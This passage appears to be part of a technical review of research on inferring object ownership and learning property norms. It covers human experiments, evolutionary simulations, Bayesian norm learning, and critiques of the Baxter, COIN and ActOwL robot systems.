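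The second experiment varied what the taker knew. For instance, a colleague stuck a note saying "Enjoy!" on the strawberries, but in one version a cleaner threw the note away before the taker came. Participants more often called the taking wrong when the taker didn't know of the permission (31% against 11%), although a regression did not confirm the difference. They named the taker as the owner in 60% and 67% of cases, which was not a significant difference. The mug model would predict no difference, because it makes ownership depend on what the owner agreed to, not on what the taker knew. But the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

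The third experiment used arbitrary customs, such as giving the window seat to people in green coats in a fictional country. Among participants who read about someone knowingly breaking the custom, 67% called the act wrong, yet 80% said the person now owned what he had taken. When he broke it unknowingly, 45% said he owned it. Blazsek and Heintz think the 80% is probably noise, and they point out that participants may have understood "own" as "have". This reading is natural for a train seat. It would also explain why 38% of people in the first experiment said the taker owned an item that the person he took it from apparently meant to keep. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people infer intentions from where an object is placed than that they distinguish ownership from possession.

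Evidence from children is weaker. *The role of age, theory of mind, and linguistic ability* describes an earlier study in which Rochat and colleagues gave children a false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that someone else can believe something untrue. The children's answers did not correlate with whom they picked as owners, but the study used only one such task and would probably have missed a modest link.

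A brief search found no published probabilistic model of hidden owners fitted to people's judgments. The closest work is by Zhang, Bloom and Jara-Ettinger (2024). In *People Have Systematically Different Ownership Intuitions in Seemingly Simple Cases*, they showed 120 American adults simple events in which an object changes hands, systematically varying the details. People agreed about some events and sharply disagreed about others. Another 120 people overestimated how much others would agree. The pattern of individual answers suggested at least two intuitive theories of ownership, one centred on intentions and one that prioritises physical possession.

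This would make the mug model harder to fit. If half of the participants are certain that Ann owns the mug and half are certain that Ben does, a model that gives Ann and Ben each a 0.5 probability of being the owner matches the average answer but no individual participant's. A better model would have two sets of transfer norms and estimate which set each person uses. These differences between people also matter for what a robot may do, since Zhang and colleagues found that people's ownership intuitions predicted whether they thought it acceptable to use, alter, control or destroy the object, even when the experimenters didn't mention ownership.

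### Why a possession norm would last

The mug model takes its norms as given. Biologists and social scientists have used games and simulations to ask why anyone would respect another's possession.

A standard starting point is the hawk-dove game, associated with the biologist John Maynard Smith. Two animals meet over a resource worth, for example, 4 points. A hawk fights for it and a dove does not. When two hawks meet, one gains 4 points and the other loses 10 from injury, so each averages −3. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 points and the dove gets none. Two doves average 2 points each.

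Maynard Smith added a strategy he called "bourgeois," in which an animal plays hawk when it holds the resource and dove when its opponent does. If everyone does this and each is the holder half the time, nobody fights and everyone averages 2 points. A dove that enters this population averages 1, and a hawk averages 0.5 because half its opponents are holders who fight back. Neither can spread, so respect for the holder lasts without police or courts.

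The opposite rule, under which the holder always yields to the newcomer, gives the same payoffs and is just as stable. The game therefore explains why some convention would persist, but not why it favours the holder. In the game, the holder is whoever has the resource at the moment, so the bourgeois strategy protects Ben once he has taken Ann's mug.

Simulations can include more social conditions. *Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes* (Flentge, Polani and Uthmann, 2001) summarises a 1995 simulation by Conte and Castelfranchi in which agents gather food and may attack each other while eating. Attacks and inequality were lowest, and average strength highest, when each agent owned the food that appeared near it and no agent could attack it while it ate that food. Later versions showed how much these results depend on everyone following the norm. In mixed populations, the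 agents who respected ownership were the weakest, and they nearly caught up only when neighbours could tell each other who the cheats were. When Saam and Harrer introduced unequal inheritance, the same norm increased inequality.

Flentge and colleagues tested whether such a norm could become established. They put 400 agents on a grid where sugar grows and ran each setting 100 times for 2,000 steps. An agent with the "possession meme", a behaviour agents can copy from each other, marks cells as its own and collects no sugar from cells that others have marked. Without the meme, populations survived only if agents needed very little food. The meme often let them survive in harsher conditions, because sugar could build up on land that other agents left alone. But when food needs were low, the land supported about 150 fewer agents with the meme than without it, since some sugar went to waste on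 cells whose owners could not see them.

When only half of the agents started with the meme, it died out in all but two runs. Agents who ignored the marks got more food in the short term and had more children, and in harsh conditions the whole population then starved. The norm took hold more often if every agent with the meme also fined violators four units of sugar and lost nothing by doing so, especially when agents could see far and so witnessed more violations. If punishers did lose something, agents who respected the marks but didn't fine violators did better than those who did. Punishers became rarer, and respect for the marks then declined.

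Any agent close enough can see the marks, so no agent has to infer an owner. The simulation deletes the marks when their owner dies, and it has no gifts, loans or bequests. The result is therefore about respect for first possession and doesn't cover the transfers that made Ben's case difficult.

### Learning the rules by watching others

An agent that joins an existing society can instead infer its norms from how people behave. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built such agents for a simulated world with apple orchards, a river that gets dirty and a marked territory for each agent. The agents use Bayesian rule induction. They start with 68 possible rules, each with a prior probability of 0.05, and update these probabilities as evidence comes in. One rule forbids stepping onto a cell that holds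 an apple in someone else's territory.

The learner assumes that everyone else knows the rules and mostly follows them while pursuing their own interests. It uses planning to predict how agents would probably act if a given rule existed, and compares this with what they do. If a hungry agent doesn't take an apple from a neighbour's land, that is evidence of a property norm. With made-up numbers for illustration, if agents leave such an apple alone 90% of the time when the norm exists and 30% when it doesn't, each apple left alone triples the odds that the norm exists. Six in a row raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.97. The calculation has the same form as the one for Ben's mug, except that the hidden variable is a rule.

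In one experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents who followed five rules. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the rules, where a rule counted as found once the learner gave it a probability of at least 0.95. By comparison, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan cite trial-and-error methods that need millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules the learner believed in were real, or roughly four real rules and nine that nobody was following.

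Some of the errors came from coincidences in what the learner observed. The experienced agents kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while it was very dirty and concluded that moving then was forbidden. Other errors came from overlapping rules. To keep the calculation manageable, the learner updated each rule as if it were the only one, so a single observation could support several rules at once. When an agent left another's apple alone, for example, that counted as evidence for both the ban on taking other agents' apples and the broader ban on entering their land. A robot with this flaw would probably leave other people's things alone, but it might also refuse to enter Ann's office to collect the mug she wanted washed.

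These agents kept their norms without any punishment, whereas respect for marks died out among Flentge and colleagues' agents unless someone enforced it. The difference arose because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built in a penalty of 1 point, the value of an apple, for breaking a prohibition, which gave their agents a motive to follow any rule they believed existed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that designers can often do this for a machine, but a robot's human colleagues have their own motives. Unlike the mug model, which is given the norms and infers an owner, their agents always knew who owned which land and had to learn the norm.

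Duties to act were harder to learn than prohibitions. One rule required farmers to pay cleaners in apples, but a farmer had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed. The learner's confidence in this rule averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps, because it counted the failures as evidence that the rule did not exist. When new agents replaced those that died, a ban on picking apples where few were left survived even with lifespans of 50 steps, while the duties to clean and pay faded out even with lifespans of 600. Returning a borrowed mug is also a duty to act, so a machine that learned only by watching might learn "don't take Ann's mug" well before "give it back".

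## A robot that learns ownership rules from correction

Tan and colleagues built a robot that has to infer who owns what and learn norms at the same time, mostly from people telling it what it may not do. They knew of no earlier system that had applied norm learning to ownership.

### Three stores

The robot keeps what it knows about ownership in three places:

1. A set of norms, written as rules in a simple logical language. The rule "forbid trash if ownedBy any" stops the robot from throwing away anything that has an owner. A rule can also refer to an object's colour or to the area where it lies.
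2. A database of permissions for single objects. Each entry allows or forbids one act on one thing, so the database can hold exceptions. For example, the robot might be free to handle all of Blake's possessions except a favourite pencil.
3. A graph that links objects to people. Each link carries the probability that this person owns this object.

The robot is rarely certain who owns an object, so a rule usually applies to that object only with some probability. Suppose the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows of. The rule against throwing away owned objects then applies to the wallet with a probability of 0.75. If that is above a threshold set by the user, the robot leaves the wallet alone. Otherwise, it throws the wallet away.

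### Four ways to change the rules

Each permission in the database is a training example. A rule covers an example if it forbids that act on that object, and a good set of rules covers the forbidden examples and leaves out the allowed ones. Coverage can be partial. If the robot is allowed to throw away a can but thinks there is a 20% chance that someone owns it, the rule against throwing away owned things counts as 0.2 of a false alarm.

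Standard rule-learning programs are designed to learn from a large, fixed set of examples. A robot in an office gets examples one at a time, and its rules should not change drastically with each one. Someone may also tell it a general rule. Tan and colleagues therefore wrote four procedures, one for each kind of instruction. The remarks in the table are invented.

| What a person says | Procedure | What the robot does |
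|---|---|---|
| "Don't throw this away" | Cover an example | Looks for a rule that forbids this case and as few allowed cases as possible |
| "You can throw this away" | Uncover an example | Cuts an exception out of each rule that forbade it |
| "Don't throw my things away" | Add a rule | Narrows the rule to avoid cases people have allowed, then adds it |
| "You can throw white things away" | Subtract a rule | Narrows the permission to avoid cases people have forbidden, then cuts it out of the existing rules |

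Suppose the robot has been allowed to bin a red can that belonged to nobody, and Ann then stops it from binning her red mug. To cover the new example, the robot starts with a rule that has no conditions, "forbid trash", which would stop it from throwing anything away. It then adds conditions by beam search, which keeps only the few best candidates at each step. The condition "if isColored red" scores badly because it still covers the can. The condition "if ownedBy any" covers the mug but not the can. If the score is good enough, the robot adopts the rule and deletes any others that have become redundant.

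But "forbid trash if ownedBy Ann" would score just as well, because the score counts only the allowed cases that a rule wrongly covers. The robot can't tell from one mug whether only Ann's things are off limits or everybody's are. Tan and colleagues do not say how the search chooses between two rules with equal scores.

Suppose the robot has adopted the broader rule and Ben tells it to bin his white cup. The robot looks for a narrower version of the rule that covers the cup but few of the things people have told it to keep. It might find "owned by Ben" or "owned and white". If it finds "owned and white", the remaining rule forbids throwing away only owned things that are not white, so it no longer protects Ann's white plate. If every narrower version covers too many forbidden things, the robot keeps its rule, and the cup remains an exception in the database.

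When a person states a rule, the robot may narrow it but never widens it. Tan and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which describe what cooperative speakers do. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while she is using it, and expect the listener to infer that from context. She almost never means that the robot shouldn't touch anybody's stuff. The robot should learn that broader norm too, but it has to learn it from examples or from someone who states it.

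### Guessing the owner of a new object

The rules are of little use unless the robot has some idea who owns what. People tell it who owns some objects ("This is my desk"), and it learns from these claims to predict who owns the rest. It uses kernel logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a person owns a new object from how closely the object resembles others whose owners are known. Each person has a separate predictor, which takes into account the object's position in three dimensions, its colour, and when each person last interacted with it.

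These inputs let the robot learn, for instance, that things on a desk probably belong to whoever sits there, but they leave out most of the information five-year-olds use to judge ownership. The predictor has no record of who had an object first or where it came from. If Ben carries Ann's mug to his desk and drinks from it, the mug's position and the time of last use both suggest it is his. Only a claim by Ann would correct this, because a person's claim to an object replaces the robot's prediction for that person.

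Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (*Whose Is This?*, 2026) later compared their household robot with what they called a Tan-style baseline, which named the right set of owners for only 11% of the objects that several people used. But this baseline assigns each object to its last user and has no positions, claims or norms, so the 11% doesn't measure the original system's performance.

### What a ban reveals about the owner

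The robot can also work backwards from a ban to an owner, using the version of Bayes' rule that the first section described. Suppose its only rule is "forbid trash if ownedBy any", and it gives Ann a probability of 0.3 of owning a mug and Ben 0.4, independently of each other. (These numbers are made up.) Someone then forbids it to throw the mug away. The rule predicts such a ban if at least one of them owns the mug, so

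P(forbidden) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58

P(Ann owns it | forbidden) = 1 × 0.3 / 0.58 ≈ 0.52

P(Ben owns it | forbidden) = 1 × 0.4 / 0.58 ≈ 0.69

The results add up to more than one because Ann and Ben might own the mug together. The probability of that is now 0.12 / 0.58, or about 0.21.

The probability that nobody owns the mug has fallen from 0.42 to zero because the formula treats the rules the robot has learned as the only possible reasons for a ban. If the object is a dead battery and somebody stops the robot because batteries go in a separate bin, a robot without a rule about batteries will conclude that the battery belongs to Ann or Ben. The error would be smaller if the formula allowed for reasons outside those rules. If people forbid throwing away an ownerless object 20% of the time, the overall probability of a ban is 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.664. After a ban, the probability that Ann owns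 the object is then 0.45, the probability that Ben owns it is 0.60, and the probability that nobody does is 0.13.

Rules about one person make the problem worse. Suppose the robot's only rule about picking things up is "forbid pickUp if ownedBy Ann", and it thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain cup is hers. Its rules then imply a 1% chance that picking up the cup is forbidden, so if someone forbids it, the posterior probability that Ann owns the cup is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. The robot becomes certain that the cup is Ann's, even if the person objected only because it was full of hot coffee.

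The formula also leaves out who issued the ban. Four- and five-year-olds treat the person who grants or refuses permission as the likely owner. The robot would give Ann the same probability of owning the mug whether she or Ben objected, and likewise for Ben, unless the objector also said the mug was theirs.

### A new rule or a new owner

Suppose the robot has a rule against throwing away owned things and believes a can has no owner. Somebody then stops it from discarding the can. Either the can has an owner or there is a rule the robot doesn't know yet. A single correction is compatible with both explanations.

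The robot checks how many of the permissions people have given it conflict with its current rules. If more than 10% do, it looks for new rules. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about the owner. Tan and colleagues would have preferred to calculate the probabilities of rules and owners together, but that requires a prior probability for every possible rule, and they saw no principled way to choose those priors.

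With 40 permissions in the database and one conflict, the conflict rate is 2.5%, so the robot infers that the can probably has an owner. With five permissions, one conflict is a rate of 20%, and the robot looks for a new rule. Trusting rules more when they have a longer record of success is sensible, but the cutoff doesn't depend on the object. The robot would reason the same way about a crushed can and a wallet, although a wallet is far more likely to have an owner.

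Tan Zhi-Xuan, the lead author, later used such priors in the simulation by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, but there the owners were never in doubt.

Learning rules and ownership at the same time carries another risk. The robot may guess that a mug is Ann's because it stands near her, learn a rule partly from that guess, and then use the rule to confirm that the mug is Ann's. It would be counting the same evidence twice and would become overconfident. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues use the predictor's guess as the prior for the Bayesian step, but use the posterior only to answer questions about who owns the object, not to train the predictor or learn rules. However, this also means that a ban on binning one of Ann's mugs does not help the robot recognise the others beside it.

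### The simulations

To test the system, Tan and colleagues simulated a workspace with three people and 20 coloured blocks. Each person owned five blocks, and the other five belonged to nobody. Blocks with the same owner lay close together, and colours were random. On average, people had last touched their own blocks 10 seconds earlier and other people's about 1,000 seconds earlier. This arrangement suits a predictor that relies on position and recent use, and ownership would be harder to predict in a shared kitchen.

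The robot had to discover three norms: not to throw away anything owned, not to pick up anything belonging to person 2, and not to collect anything red. The table gives the accuracy of the rules it learned, followed by their F1 score, averaged over the three acts and 100 trials. F1 combines the share of predicted bans that are real with the share of real bans that are predicted, so it is low if the robot misses many bans.

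| Objects with known permissions | Owners certain | Owners known with 40–80% certainty | No learning, everything allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.889 / 0.840 | 0.583 / 0 |
| Half | 0.945 / 0.875 | 0.842 / 0.724 | 0.583 / 0 |
| A quarter | 0.787 / 0.523 | 0.761 / 0.519 | 0.583 / 0 |

(In their description of the set-up, Tan and colleagues give the middle condition as 75% of the objects, but their results are for half.)

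A robot that allows everything is right about throwing away for only five of the 20 blocks, but right about picking up and about collecting for roughly 15 each, which gives the accuracy of 0.583. Forbidding everything, a comparison the paper does not report, would give an accuracy of only about 0.42 but an F1 of about 0.55. That is slightly higher than the robot's F1 when it was given permissions for five of the 20 blocks, so by this measure five blocks were too few for it to do better than forbidding everything.

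The robot was also sometimes highly accurate without having found the right rule. When it knew all the owners and had permissions for at least half of the blocks, its rules generally resembled the real ones. With less information, they often differed considerably, because many rules can fit a few examples. A wrong rule that fits 20 blocks on a table may fail in a different setting. Tan and colleagues say that a user can always tell the robot the correct rule, but the user has to notice the mistake first.

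In a test of ownership, the robot learned the owners and permissions for half of the blocks and had to predict the owners of the rest. Inferring ownership from bans did not help. Accuracy was 0.904 without the inference, 0.897 when the robot used it with rules it had learned, and 0.896 when it was given the correct rules. Tan and colleagues explain that the robot was learning owners along with permissions, so bans had nothing to add. They say the inference does find the right owners when the robot hears only permissions, but they omit those results because they follow from the formula. The published figures therefore support the predictor's accuracy of about 0.90 but not the step from a ban to an owner. Even with such figures, a simulation where every ban came from a known rule would not have revealed the battery problem.

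The last simulation combined all the parts. The robot started out knowing no norms or owners, and was ordered to collect or throw away every block unless a norm forbade it. Whenever it acted wrongly or wrongly refused to act, it learned whether the action was allowed, and also who owned the block if the rule depended on ownership.

| Task | Robot's mistakes | If it allowed everything | If it refused everything | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy about owners |
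|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect all | 6.30 | 8.75 | 11.25 | 0.975 | 0.344 |
| Throw all away | 6.32 | 15 | 5 | 0.877 | 0.822 |

The column for refusing everything is again added here, and follows from the set-up, in which the robot may throw away only the five blocks that nobody owns. After only 20 examples, the robot beat the policy of allowing everything on both tasks, as Tan and colleagues stress. On the throwing-away task, however, a robot that never moved would have made fewer mistakes. That robot would have been useless, while the learner ended up with mostly correct rules that it could use afterwards. But the total counts a block wrongly left on the table the same as a block wrongly thrown away, and Tan and colleagues do not report how many mistakes were of each kind, which is the number that would matter most to Ann.

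The collecting task also shows that a robot can learn almost perfectly when to act while being mostly wrong about who owns what. The only relevant ownership norm concerned person 2, so the robot was told about the ownership of only that person's blocks. Its wrong beliefs would start to matter if it were given a new task.

### The demonstration on Baxter

Tan and colleagues also ran the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot, and filmed three scenarios. The film is a demonstration and gives no success rates.

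In the opening scenario, a user, Xuan, asks Baxter to clear the workspace. When Baxter is about to throw away a red object, Xuan calls out, "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter takes this as a claim to the object, a ban on discarding it and a norm about Xuan's things. It correctly predicts that the other red objects are also his and finishes clearing up without touching them.

A newcomer, Jake, then tells Baxter to throw away the object Xuan had saved. Baxter refuses and apologises. Jake says the object is his alone and repeats the order, and this time Baxter throws it away.

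Tan and colleagues present this as a success, because the norm protected only Xuan's things and no longer applied once the object was Jake's. The robot did follow the rule correctly, but Jake offered no evidence except his word, and Xuan had already said the opposite. If both claims had stood, the robot would have stored the object as jointly owned and the norm would still have protected it, but Jake's claim to *exclusive* ownership removed Xuan from the record. The database should also have contained Xuan's ban on discarding this object, and Tan and colleagues do not explain why the ban did not stop the robot.

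Five-year-olds also believe people who say who owns something, but in those experiments nobody had contradicted the speaker. Baxter had received two conflicting statements and an order to do something it could not undo. It could have asked Xuan. A robot that resists an order but accepts a one-sentence claim of ownership does not protect property from anyone who knows to make that claim.

In the remaining scenario, Baxter knows from the start who owns each block. It is told that it may not pick up three of the owned blocks but may pick up an unowned one. From these four examples it infers that it should not pick up anything owned, and it refuses when someone asks it to pick up another of Xuan's blocks.

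### Whatever is not forbidden is allowed

All the norms in the system are prohibitions, and the robot assumes that it may do anything they do not forbid. Tan and colleagues chose this default for simplicity and practicality. With this default, the robot can start work before anybody has taught it anything, people need to speak up only when something goes wrong, and a short list of prohibitions is easy to read and correct.

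A robot that learns from correction can harm whoever owns the first object of each kind it encounters. A new robot will throw away Ann's mug unless somebody stops it, and the correction that teaches it the norm may come too late to save the mug. The word "any" in a rule also covers only people the robot knows of. A visitor who leaves her scarf on a chair isn't in the graph, so if the robot is confident that the scarf isn't Ann's or Ben's, it will treat it as ownerless. The household robot in *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) can answer that an owner is unknown, which at least distinguishes the scarf from rubbish.

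The default becomes riskier when nobody is watching. In the task simulation, if no correction came, the robot assumed its prediction was right and stored it as a new example. This was safe because the simulated instructor corrected every mistake. In an office at night, however, the robot could bin Ann's mug, hear no objection and record that throwing away such a mug is allowed. The false example would then count against any rule that protected similar mugs.

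Forbidding everything by default would avoid these errors, but the robot would have to ask before emptying a wastepaper basket. A compromise is to make the default depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose, for illustration, that throwing away something owned is 20 times as bad as leaving a piece of rubbish on the desk. If p is the probability that the thing has an owner, throwing it away is worthwhile only if

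20 × p < 1 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be below 1/21, or about 0.05. If wiping the same object by mistake is only as bad as leaving it dusty, the robot should wipe it whenever p is below 0.5. Tan and colleagues describe a single threshold for obeying rules, set by the user. Separate thresholds for separate acts would be a small change, and would let the robot be careful with the bin and relaxed with the duster.

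### Borrowing and conflicting norms

Tan and colleagues write that a good robot should distinguish an unowned tool from one that a colleague has temporarily shared. Their system cannot fully do this, and they list norms that involve time, such as those for borrowing, among its gaps. If Ann lets the robot use her screwdriver until five o'clock, the database can record that the robot may pick it up, but not that the permission ends. If she lends the screwdriver to Ben, the database cannot record the loan at all, because the system's norms apply only to the robot's own actions. Unless Ann has claimed the screwdriver, the robot treats Ben's use of it as evidence that he owns it. Seven years later, Hashimoto and colleagues still listed the failure to model borrowing among the main weaknesses of earlier methods, including this one.

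Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan wrote duties in a format that could express part of a loan. Each duty has a condition that triggers it, a result that must follow and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps. "If Ben borrows the screwdriver, Ann must have it back by five" has the same form. A full loan would also need a matching permission that expires at the same time.

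The other gaps that Tan and colleagues list include the wider rights and duties that come with ownership, learning norms by watching how people treat each other's things, and deciding between conflicting norms or goals. Conflict hardly arises in their own experiments, because a robot that has only prohibitions can satisfy all of them by doing nothing. It arises once the robot also has duties. If Ann's bicycle blocks a fire exit, the robot cannot follow both "don't move other people's things" and "keep the exit clear", so it needs a way to decide which takes priority. Joint ownership causes similar trouble even without duties. If Ann and Ben own a table together, and Ann tells the robot to throw it out while Ben tells it not to, the graph can represent both of them as owners, but nothing in the system determines whose instruction the robot should follow.

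## Household robots that guess the owner and ask when unsure

Baxter accepted Jake's claim to an object without checking it with Xuan. Some newer household robots can ask who owns an object. They are designed for instructions such as "bring me my cup", which a robot can carry out only if it knows whose cup is whose. Hashimoto and colleagues built COIN ("context-aware ownership inference with interaction"), in which a language model guesses who owns each object and the robot then asks the residents about the objects it is least sure of.

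### How the model scores each resident

The test home has three residents: Bob, a father who works in an office; Mary, a mother and homemaker; and Tom, their son, who is at elementary school. For each object, the robot sends GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a prompt containing:

- each resident's name, role and occupation
- the kind of object it is
- a summary of who has used it, how often, how recently and in what way
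- the five nearest objects, with their owners if known
- the five objects that look most like it, with their owners if known

The usage summary separates using an object from cleaning or carrying it, since Mary might wash Tom's cup every day without ever drinking from it.

The model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each resident. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so all three residents can score highly for the sofa. A fixed rule then treats the top-scoring residents as co-owners if each scores at least 0.80, their scores lie within 0.08 of each other, and the next resident scores at least 0.20 less. If Mary scores 0.92, Tom 0.88 and Bob 0.30, Mary and Tom count as co-owners. If Tom scores 0.78 instead, they don't.

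Residents' roles help the model guess who owns an object, but they also lead it to rely on stereotypes. Before the robot had asked anything, the model already strongly favoured Bob as the laptop's owner. Such guesses suited the experiment because Hashimoto and colleagues deliberately included objects that fit a resident's role, such as a computer for the working father. If Mary ran a business from home, the same guess could be wrong, and the robot might be too confident to ask.

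### From scores to a question

The resident may own more or less than 80% of the objects that a language model scores at 0.8. COIN therefore uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns the model's scores into a set of answers. The set contains the right answer with a chosen frequency, here at least 80%, even if the scores are poorly calibrated.

The method needs some calibration objects whose owners are known. In a made-up example with nine such objects, each with one owner, the model gives the owners scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.40. Each object's shortfall is 1 minus its owner's score, so the shortfalls run from 0.05 to 0.60. The eighth smallest shortfall, 0.30, becomes the cutoff.

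If a tenth object comes from the same population, its shortfall is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. The chance that it is no larger than the eighth smallest of the other nine is therefore at least 8 in 10. A shortfall of at most 0.30 means a score of at least 0.70, so the robot's set of plausible owners includes every resident who scores 0.70 or more. For a cup with scores of 0.75 for Mary, 0.72 for Tom and 0.10 for Bob, the set is {Mary, Tom}.

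Hashimoto and colleagues say they measure uncertainty by the size of this set, but their formula is 1 minus the average score of the people in it. The two measures can rank objects differently. The cup has two plausible owners and an uncertainty of 0.265. A book for which only Tom passes the threshold, with a score of 0.70, has an uncertainty of 0.30, so the robot would ask about the book first. A sofa for which all three residents score 0.95 has the largest possible set but an uncertainty of only 0.05. The average is probably the better measure for shared things, since three high scores can mean three owners.

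After each answer, the robot treats that object's owners as settled, rescores every object it hasn't asked about, and asks about the one it is least certain of. It stops when it is about as certain of every object's owners as it was for the most certain 5% of the calibration objects, or when it has asked as many questions as there are objects. This certainty threshold is demanding, and it is set separately from the 80% guarantee.

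### What the guarantee covers

With one owner per object, the guarantee works as described. For objects with several owners, COIN calculates the shortfall from the true owner with the highest score:

shortfall = 1 − (highest score among the true owners)

The calculation guarantees only that, with probability at least 0.8, *at least one* true owner is in the set. The shortfall stays below the cutoff whenever the best-rated owner passes the threshold, whatever the other owners score. Hashimoto and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that *all* the true owners are in the set with that probability.

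Suppose Mary and Tom own a games console together, and the model gives Mary 0.90 and Tom 0.50. The threshold is 0.70, so the set is {Mary}. The calibration counts this as a success with a shortfall of 0.10, although Tom is missing. If every object were like the console, every set would contain at least one owner, but none would contain all of them.

Using the *lowest* score among the true owners in the formula would fix this. The shortfall would then be below the cutoff only when every true owner passed the threshold, so the stated guarantee would hold. But the threshold would usually drop, so the sets would also include more borrowers.

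The guarantee is also an average over objects, so the sets could include the true owner of every laptop, miss the owners of most cups, and still meet the 80% target. It also assumes that new objects resemble the calibration objects. COIN fixes its cutoff in advance, but each answer changes the information in later prompts, so later scores may not be comparable with the calibration scores. Hashimoto and colleagues don't report how often their sets contained the true owners, so it is unclear whether these problems mattered in practice.

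### The simulated home

The test home is simulated and contains 34 objects. Hashimoto and colleagues took seven days of usage records, 3,425 events, from HOMER, a dataset of how household objects move during daily routines. HOMER doesn't record who owns or uses each object, so they assigned the owners by hand and generated the users. Some objects were used only by their owner, some were occasionally borrowed by other residents, and the rest were used about equally often by several people.

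The main measure is subset accuracy, the share of objects for which the system names exactly the right set of owners. The numbers of objects in the table's column headings are worked out from the accuracies because the paper does not give them.

| Method | All 34 objects | One user (10) | Sometimes borrowed (15) | Several users (9) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent user | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.111 | 0 |
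| Most frequent user | 0.647 | 1.000 | 0.733 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Language model with location and appearance only | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.133 | 0.189 | 0 |
| ActOwL | 0.674 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.878 | 19.7 |
| COIN | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 28.4 |

The baseline that picks the most recent user is the one modelled loosely on Tan and colleagues' robot.

COIN made only four errors in 340 judgments, over ten runs with 34 objects each. But it asked an average of 28.4 questions per run, and asking about every object would have taken only about six more. If the residents' answers were always right, they settled 84% of the objects, and COIN guessed correctly on about 93% of the remaining 5.6 per run.

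The ablations, in which Hashimoto and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, also indicate that the final accuracy came mostly from people telling the robot the answer. Without questions, accuracy fell to 0.574, slightly below both rules based only on who used the object. Accuracy was 0.985 without the residents' roles and 0.988 without the usage history, but the robot then needed 33.3 and 32.5 questions respectively, so the context saved it a few questions.

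The baselines did better at telling owners from borrowers than their accuracy suggests. The rule that picks the most frequent user found a true owner for all 34 objects, and its 12 mistakes were all on objects with several owners, where it can name only one. By contrast, the language model without questions named about five people per run who owned no part of the object. The rule did well partly because of how the borrowing was simulated, with an owner using each object more than any borrower did. In a real home, Tom might use Bob's old tablet every day, and counting uses could then pick the wrong person.

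A fairer test would let the frequency rule name several owners and ask as many questions as COIN. Hashimoto and colleagues didn't run one, so it isn't clear how much of COIN's advantage depends on the language model. COIN might also avoid a larger share of questions in a home with hundreds of objects, where each answer could help with many other objects, but this can't be tested in a home with 34.

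### How Tom's cup became Mary's

In one of its errors, COIN attributed Tom's cup to Mary. At first, the model's scores did not clearly favour either of them. The scores moved towards Mary as the robot asked about other objects, and the model ended up with high confidence that the cup was hers.

Hashimoto and colleagues explain that guesses about different objects can reinforce each other. The prompt for an object lists the known owners of nearby and similar-looking objects, including owners the model has guessed with high confidence as well as those a resident has named. Suppose a cup stands beside a plate, and the model slightly favours Mary as the owner of both. Once it is confident about the plate, the next prompt for the cup lists Mary as the plate's known owner. The cup's score for Mary rises, and the cup can then count as evidence about who owns a bowl, although no new observation supports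 any of these guesses.

The questioning rule makes such an error hard to correct, because the robot asks about the objects it is least certain of and so is unlikely to ask about a confident mistake. Tan and colleagues avoided a similar loop by keeping inferred owners out of the data from which their robot learned. COIN could do the same by listing only owners whom residents had confirmed, though it would then need to ask more questions. It could also ask about a few randomly chosen objects whose owners it thinks it knows, which would at least show how often its confident guesses are wrong.

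### Choosing the most informative question

COIN asks about the object with the least certain owner. An earlier system from the same group, ActOwL, asks the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected drop in uncertainty after an answer. Hashimoto, Hasegawa and colleagues measure this uncertainty as entropy in *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects*. If an object is equally likely to be Bob's or Mary's, its entropy is 1 bit, and a reliable answer removes all of it. If the odds are 9 to 1, there are only 0.47 bits to remove.

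ActOwL's probabilistic model assumes that one person's belongings tend to lie close together and look alike, so an answer about one object also changes its estimates for others. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that asking who owns a cup or an umbrella would remove 1 bit of uncertainty about that object. The umbrella hangs alone in the hall, but the cup stands among four similar objects, and learning its owner would also remove 0.2 bits of uncertainty about each of them. Asking about the cup would therefore remove 1.8 bits in total, so the robot should ask about it first, whereas COIN's rule would treat the cup and the umbrella alike.

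ActOwL also reduces the number of questions by having a language model sort objects into owned and shared, then asking only about the owned ones. COIN has no such step, and in the simulated home it asked about the sofa and the bed. But an error in ActOwL's sorting is hard to undo, because the robot never asks about an object sorted as shared. The language model sorts objects only by kind. In the paper's illustration, "phone" is sorted as shared, which is right for a telephone on the kitchen wall but wrong for a mobile.

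Hashimoto and colleagues tested ActOwL in a simulated home and a real laboratory, and found that it grouped objects by owner more accurately than the baselines, with fewer questions. In the COIN comparison, ActOwL asked roughly nine fewer questions than COIN but was much less accurate. It had no usage history or information about roles. The figures for ActOwL also contain mistakes. Its accuracies for the three kinds of object imply an overall accuracy of about 0.76, not the 0.674 given, and the standard deviation for borrowed objects is given as 1.17, which is impossible for values between 0 and 1. COIN's lead over ActOwL is therefore less certain than it appears from the table.

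### What an answer is worth

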